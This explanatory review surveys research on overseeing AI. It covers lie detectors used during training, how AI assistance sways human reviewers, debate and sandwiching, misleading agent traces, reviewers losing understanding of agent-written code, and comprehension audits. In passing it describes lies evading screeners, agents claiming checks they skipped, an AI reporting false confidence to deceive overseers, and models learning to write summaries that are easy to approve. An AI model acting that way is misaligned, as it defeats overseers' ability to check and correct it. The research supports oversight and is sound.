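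A variant called SOLiD-Defer doesn't use the expensive reviewers once the detector is ready. Instead, it penalises every flagged answer, including truthful ones. It worked about as well as the full method, with an undetected-lie rate of roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies in the training data.

Both versions depend on training the detector on the right data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on the target task and others on two different datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, then set each to catch 90% of lies. The last column below shows how many false alarms each detector would raise, at the same rate, in the invented collection of 100,000 transcripts.

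| Model and detector training data | Truthful answers flagged | Hours to read all flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same task | 0.3% | 62 |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 344 |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 1,198 |
| Qwen, same task | 1.9% | 195 |
| Qwen, MASK | 43% to 67% | 3,603 to 5,593 |

All these detectors catch the same share of lies, but the worst would save reviewers only about a third of their reading. A detector trained on other models' text also did badly on the model's own answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a high share of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to match the detector's training data to the data used for fine-tuning.

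The test was simpler than real labelling. Every pair contained one truthful answer and one lie, and the lie always contradicted something in the conversation. The researchers say that a monitor that only reads the text would do better here than an activation-based detector. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would catch lies that can't be identified from the text, which is where developers would need it most.

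Training against a screener can also make its measured catch rate outdated. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked for this by retraining the detector on the updated model's activations, and the rate of undetected lies barely changed. Developers with other models or screeners can't assume the same result, so they need to label new answers from the updated model, including a random sample of unflagged ones, because any answers that evade the screener will be among those.

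## How explanations and AI assistance affect human judgement

People who review flagged transcripts or label answers often see an AI's verdict beside the text, with reasons. This can save time and point out things a tired reader would miss. It can also mislead the reader, and an average score doesn't show how often that happens.

### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

A study of AI assistance needs to measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The results for assisted people can then be compared with those for unassisted people, to see whether the assistance helps, and with those for the AI alone, to see whether the person adds anything. Researchers should also measure how long people take, and report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

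Here is an invented example with 100 cases. The numbers are correct judgements.

| | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 56 | 72 | 80 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 78 | 80 |

AI assistance raises people's accuracy by 10 points, but it halves the number of correct judgements they make when the AI is wrong, which is when human oversight is most needed. Accepting every AI answer unread would also have been slightly more accurate than the assisted judgements.

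If the AI is right on a share a of the cases, the change in accuracy is

Δ = a × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

or 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 points here. On harder cases, where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same gains and losses give 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. An assistant that looks useful on a whole dataset can therefore be useless on the difficult cases that developers send to people.

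In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, warned that an average gain can hide this kind of harm.

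*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *under-reliance*, the counterpart of over-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance includes some errors that people would have made alone because the cases are hard. Google DeepMind's researchers use a stricter test and count over-reliance only if wrong advice makes people do worse than they would have done without it, which requires an unassisted group for comparison.

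### Sandwiching, critiques and debate

In a *sandwiching* experiment, the AI performs better on a subject than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the AI, and researchers check those answers against the experts'. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who chatted with a language model did better than either unassisted people or the model alone on exam questions and on questions about long passages.

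In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. This strategy gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, ten percentage points better than the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

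Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people chat for longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues also say that their account doesn't explain the gain on the long passages.

AI-written critiques point out flaws for a person to consider. The best-known example is CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds bugs in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

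In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. It works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Later experiments had more positive results, but mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

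The positive results also depend on the comparison. Researchers usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it would give anyway, as an ordinary assistant does. That answer is usually right, so open consultancy is harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

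These results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions about medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right, and gave their own answer before seeing any AI output.

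In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with GPT-3.5 as a chat partner. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

The arguments made people more cautious. Chatting with the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Starting from 50%, that means moving to 74% or to 83%. Those who read the arguments were also right more often on the questions the model had got wrong, but that comparison was exploratory, and GPT-3.5 did not always stick to its original answer. The researchers read 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person reached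 the right one. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

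More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion as well.

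Misleading sources could have produced the same drift. If web pages mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, people might have made the same mistakes without seeing its answer. Ten people did research without AI help, too few to settle the matter. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's own, raising scores for weak researchers and lowering them for strong ones.

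### Reviewing court cases with cited evidence

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less money.

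The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, a language model picks out relevant quotations from the case file, and a program discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then uses the remaining quotations to write a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") with a short explanation. The reviewer can click a citation to see the original page.

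The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 6.0%. Reviews were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The table shows accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Student alone | Student with AI | AI alone |
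|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Averaged over all seven requirements, the students scored about 88% alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant scored 93% by itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from the assistant scoring higher than an unaided student. The students may have added a percentage point to the assistant's score, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted one on a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly.

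The study provides less evidence on how well people catch defective cases, because few cases were defective. In 11 reviews, the case had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Unassisted students rejected eight of the 11, and assisted students rejected nine. For the debtor's address, unassisted students caught 13 of 19 defects, and assisted students caught 12. Many of the gains from assistance came from fewer false alarms on valid cases.

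The students also had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so the effect on busy, experienced court staff could be larger or smaller. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether people check the citations less as they get used to the assistant.

### One recommendation or arguments for several

The court assistant recommends an answer and justifies it. An alternative, called *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against several answers and leaves the choice to the user. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues compared the two in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the section of the criminal code that each post broke. A third got one highlighted suggestion with a reason, a third got arguments for and against several sections, and a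 third had no AI help. Everyone with AI help saw one illegal post that the AI got right and one that it got wrong.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Arguments for and against gave a large advantage when the AI was wrong. They may cost a little accuracy when it is right, though that difference was not significant. Taking the figures at face value, the two designs break even when the AI is wrong on a share e of cases such that

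(1 − e) × 4.7 = e × 28

or e ≈ 14%. With a more accurate AI, the single suggestion gives slightly better results in less time. With a less accurate one, the arguments are worth the extra half-minute, unless errors are cheap.

Suggestions of a plausible but wrong section misled people most, and arguments for and against helped most with these errors. People needed less help to reject suggestions that had nothing to do with the post.

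The experiment may make the evaluative design look better than it is, for two reasons. First, when the AI was wrong, the evaluative design's arguments favoured the wrong section but still gave people a case for other sections, while the single suggestion gave them only the wrong answer. A real model that had overlooked the right answer might not write a useful argument for it. Second, the main accuracy comparisons are between the two kinds of help, so they don't show whether either is better than no help. Neither kind improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

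### Google DeepMind's rater assistance

Bridgers's talk included no results, but Jain and colleagues published them the following year. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from Google's Gemini's answers to real users, was factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

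The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Using people's labels for these 280 and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% overall, better than either alone. Jain and colleagues call this *hybridization*.

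They then tested nine forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared these groups with an unassisted one. The table shows the two most informative forms. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
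| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations without a conclusion helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone didn't cause significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence score or the reasoning did. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

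The researchers also tried a one-round debate, showing people two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. It caused no over-reliance, but people scored 64.9%, no better than without help. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, and people may have ignored it.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it appears in the table. The advantage had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons. If there were no effect in any of the nine, and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. In a later round with people who had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 74.1%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

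Practice also affects the paper's main result, that the hybrid was 91.3% accurate with quotations and 89.3% accurate without them. The people who saw quotations took part later, and many had probably done the task before. In the round where both groups had practised, the hybrid was 90.5% accurate with quotations and 90.3% without. The gain from giving people the uncertain cases was more robust than the gain from showing them quotations.

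Even that gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on nine datasets, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. Hybrid accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect system for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it did little to show which answers to trust.

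On the least certain items, showing people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a gap from the assisted score of less than one item out of the 122 tested. People gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the uncertain parts helped with reading and search questions but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was deceptive.

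### What each design costs

These studies used different tasks and comparisons, so the figures below don't rank the designs.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations without a verdict (fact-checking) | No detectable harm | Slower than working alone |
| Verdict with citations (court cases) | People caught most errors but missed some | 26% faster than working alone |
| Arguments on several answers (illegal posts) | 74% correct, against 46% with one suggestion | 16% slower than one suggestion |
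| People judge only uncertain cases (fact-checking) | Can correct only errors the AI is unsure about | People judge 15% of cases |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer (law, medicine, Lojban) | People still moved towards wrong answers | One extra judgement per case, not timed separately |

Cited evidence made law students faster but fact-checkers slower. This is probably because students without assistance had to search a file of about 55 pages for a date or an amount, while a citation led straight to it. In the fact-checking task, the assistant's search results gave people more to read, and some probably followed the links too. Citations should therefore save the most time when the answer is in a long document and easy to recognise, as is often the case with an agent's transcript.

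Citations protect people only if they read the cited sources. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites work showing that people treat the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of question answering in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

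Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, with the evidence one click away on the same screen. People named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on the explanation instead. Designers who want people to read the evidence might therefore show it first and keep the explanation collapsed. This would also limit the harm from explanations with false details, which natural language autoencoders often produce.

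Giving people only the uncertain cases saves the most labour. At the rates in the Google DeepMind experiments, one unassisted judgement on every sentence would take about 76 hours, while one assisted judgement on each of the 280 uncertain sentences would take about 19. But the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about, which nobody checked. An AI trying to deceive its overseers could also report high confidence. As with a screener, people still need to check a random sample of the cases they would otherwise skip.

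Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice is the hardest design to assess. Warren and colleagues list it among the established ways to reduce over-reliance, because it makes people think first. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments judged first, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to resist the AI. The method probably works better for people who know enough to form their own view.

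### Long accounts of an AI's work

Agents often deliver their work with a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps they supposedly took. The trace may describe a check of every requirement even if the agent skipped some. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such accounts mislead AI overseers, which many developers use to check other models' work.

Five language models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task had several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and a wrong recommendation broke exactly one of them. The models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the trace, from none to a long one with a claim that the requirement at issue had been double-checked.

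The long traces did not hide errors, since overseers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews didn't state which restaurant they were about, overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. For one Qwen model, this rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the trace that included a claim of double-checking. The rate changed little for two Claude Opus models.

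To describe this, Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. Let H be the share of bad work it rejects, F the share of good work it rejects, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower c means the overseer rejects more readily. When overseers saw a detailed trace instead of none, d′ rose only from 2.42 to 2.66, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the trace mainly made them more suspicious. Of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed trace would prevent about seven missed errors and add about 105 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false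 alarm.

Stating which restaurant each review was about cut the Qwen model's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Without that information, the stated reason for about 60% of wrongful rejections was that reviews could not be matched to restaurants. Even when the restaurants were identified, long traces still raised false alarms in the three models prone to them. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, some models treated the restaurant as having failed it.

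No human judged these tasks, so none of this is direct evidence about people. The human studies above mostly had the opposite result, with reasoning and confidence scores making people accept more wrong answers. The tasks also differed, because the AI overseers always had the decisive evidence in front of them, while people in the fact-checking and research experiments had to find it. A person with little time might skim a long trace and approve the work, or might distrust the trace because of its length. Giving people the same 19 tasks would show which happens more often and how much time they spend on the traces.

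The measurement also applies to people. In the court study, assistance raised the share of seriously defective cases that students rejected from 73% to 82% and lowered the share of valid ones they rejected from 18% to 9%. d′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.3 while c barely changed, so the students seem to have become better at telling the cases apart, not just more willing to approve them. The estimate is rough because there were only 11 defective cases. The traces can also affect people indirectly, because any good work that an AI overseer rejects may go back to a person for review.

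## Checking that people still understand the work they approve

An overseer can judge every item sensibly and still lose track of how the items work together. Suppose an engineer approves a change that speeds up a program by storing users' messages in a temporary file. A week later, the engineer approves another that lets an outside tool read temporary files. Each change looks sound by itself, but together they expose private messages. To notice this, the engineer would have to remember how the parts of the program fit together.

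Teams can quickly lose their understanding of the software they build. Willison (2026) quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a student team she coached. After seven or eight weeks, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody on the team could explain certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

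AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

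Some developers think people no longer need to read every line of AI-generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws earlier advice to review every line, but still wants some review of every change and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. This leaves open how much of the change that person has to understand.

### Human review in open-source AI projects

No leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the code that agents write. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, therefore measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes that others can review before a project accepts them, from the first quarter of 2024 with those from October 2025 to June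 2026. They counted only reviews and comments from each request's first eight weeks, so that older requests did not have more time to collect them.

They identified AI-written code by the traces that some tools leave, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" note. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave none. They separated out 42 high-volume accounts, each with at least 300 accepted pull requests in some quarter.

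| Pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traces | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI traces | None found | 71% | None found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

People reviewed ordinary pull requests about as often as before, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. Two changes contributed to this. Working from the published totals, the average reviewed request without AI traces grew from about 366 lines to 603, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. The ratio of comments per line is then

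(1.10 / 1.45) × (366 / 603) ≈ 0.76 × 0.61 ≈ 0.46

so larger requests account for more of the fall than shorter discussions do. Larger requests matter if reviewers have to understand the extra lines, but less if those lines are automatically generated files, which the study also counted.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers would write fewer if the code had improved or an automated reviewer had already caught the obvious faults. The sharp drop for high-volume accounts depends partly on which projects were active. In 332 repositories with steady activity throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' requests in June 2026. Comments per line fell by about as much in those repositories as in the full set, so that result is more robust. It suggests that reviewers' attention is stretched, but it doesn't measure how much they understand, and the pattern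 may differ in companies' private code.

### How agent design weakens oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires. The same person has to work with the agent toward a goal and supervise the agent. After many requests for permission, people stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Developers then take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

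As an agent does more of the work, its overseers also get less practice in the skills they need when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI use impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to debug. That experiment tested learning, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have.

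Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a confidently worded summary without checking it, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training on such approvals then teaches the model to write summaries that are easy to approve, so users check even less. The loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

The proposed remedies include grouping related actions into one review, rotating overseers, and having people regularly do the task without AI. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output and track whether overseers catch them. This seems the most useful remedy because it measures oversight directly.

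People can't rely on adapting to agents as they did to search engines. A person using a search engine evaluates the results it returns, while a person using an agent must authorise its actions as a plan unfolds. Agents are also changing too fast. These are good reasons to test the remedies now, but they don't show which remedies work.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the least understanding a person needs in a given role to oversee an AI's work meaningfully. It has three parts:

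- *Verification* is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps behind fluent text.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when something fails.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when to stop and escalate.

Strength in one of the three can't make up for weakness in another. Organisations would test each one without AI help, for example by asking engineers to diagnose a planted bug. If people fall below the threshold, the organisation should redesign the tool, narrow the person's role or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

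Lin and colleagues claim that oversight tends to collapse abruptly at the threshold, but they give no measurements of such a collapse. A single threshold also seems unlikely to fit every role, since *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they must understand and why.

For one kind of error, Gan and Gan show how to turn a requirement into a number. They use d′, the measure of how well an overseer tells good work from bad. Suppose people must catch 90% of errors while rejecting only 5% of good work. They then need

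d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.93

Someone who catches half the errors at the same false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.64. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones would estimate d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, small enough to tell these two levels apart.

The overseers should take this test without their usual automated checker, because a better checker can leave them less prepared for its failure. In one simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker worked. The organisation then had less reason to pay for practice, and people caught 21.5% of errors when the strong checker first failed, compared with 75.0% when the weak one did. These figures depend on assumed costs, but the incentive to cut practice is realistic.

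Retraining overseers after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If overseers lose 10% of their capability each month and new training takes four months to help, they need to start at 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the minimum capability required to stay above it until then.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose to enforce a standard of understanding at the companies that build the most capable models. Their *comprehension audit* tests the people responsible for a piece of work and pauses the work if they fail:

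1. Independent auditors learn the company's systems and follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. This takes months of deep access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for at its second assurance level and above.
2. The auditors select a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes. They choose some contributions at random and others for their importance or for signs of weak review.
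3. They study the contribution before telling the people responsible, who get too little notice to fill gaps in their knowledge.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer on every important aspect.
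5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. After a failure, the company pauses the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile.
7. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything, rolls back affected releases and adds safeguards.

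The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour |

In an invented example, a team builds a program that runs many experiments and automatically sends the best model to other teams. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks how the program handles runs that stop early, the team lead incorrectly says it excludes them. The code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could be selected as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every pull request.

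In the other example, a test result swings by six points, so an engineer reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify discarding the first one but still passes the audit, because it is meant to test understanding and not scientific judgement. That distinction looks hard to apply consistently, since another auditor could reasonably say that someone who can't defend an analysis doesn't understand it.

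### How often sampling would catch a gap

If teams would fail on a share f of contributions, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding a failure if f is 25%, but only a 58% chance if f is 5%.

Finding one weak team is harder. Suppose a company has ten teams that each make 20 contributions a quarter, and auditors examine two from each team. One team understands 16 of its contributions and would fail an audit of any of the other four. The chance that both audits cover contributions the team understands is (16/20) × (15/19) ≈ 63%, so the audits catch the team 37% of the time. The table also shows the results if an examination exposes a real gap only 70% of the time.

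| Chance of catching the team | One quarter | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Examination always exposes the gap | 37% | 84% |
| Examination exposes it 70% of the time | 26% | 71% |

Auditors are much more likely to find a gap if the team understands only part of every contribution. Suppose each contribution has 20 important aspects, the team can't explain four of them, and the auditors have time to ask about ten chosen at random. They would find at least one gap 96% of the time. If there is only one aspect the team can't explain, the chance falls to 50%. Good auditors would improve these odds by asking about the riskiest parts first.

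Auditors could also fail teams that do understand their work. If this happened in 5% of audits of such teams, a company with 20 audits a quarter would face about one unjustified pause every quarter.

### Objections and the missing trial

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff 150 hours, not counting onboarding and system access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. Staff would probably spend more time than this keeping up with all their work in case the auditors select it. Bodkin and colleagues want this effect, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. They accept that competition could push companies to weaken the audits, and they think external mandates that apply to every company are the best protection.

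An oral examination may also reward people who talk well. To counter this, the proposers would give short notice, ask unexpected follow-up questions and look for evidence of understanding in records from the time of the work. Auditors would also repeat answers back to check them, and allow for anxiety and limited fluency. These measures make cramming harder, but the grade still depends on how an auditor judges an explanation. Adding a planted bug, as Lin and colleagues suggest, would show whether the contributors can use what they know.

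Even experts can't fully explain why large models behave as they do. The proposers reply that the audit doesn't require this, since contributors need to understand model internals only as well as the field currently does. This standard is fair to contributors, but a team could pass without knowing what training changed inside its model. Auditors could reduce this risk by questioning the team about its transition report, including what the placebo run controlled for.

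Companies might prefer to let AI review the code. The proposers answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone makes a strong safety case for dropping it. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This would have helped, since its engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have got through.

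Nobody has tried a comprehension audit, which is the proposal's most serious weakness. The proposed pilot would not impose binding pauses and would aim for at least 90% agreement between auditors. Its designers acknowledge that if it found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

As a control, auditors could give some staff a short time to study another team's contribution and then examine them on it. If these staff passed as often as the team that made it, the examination would mostly be measuring preparation and speaking skill. The pilot also wouldn't test whether teams that pass catch more faults in their AI's work. Researchers could test this by planting faults in later contributions and comparing how many are caught by teams that passed and teams that failed.
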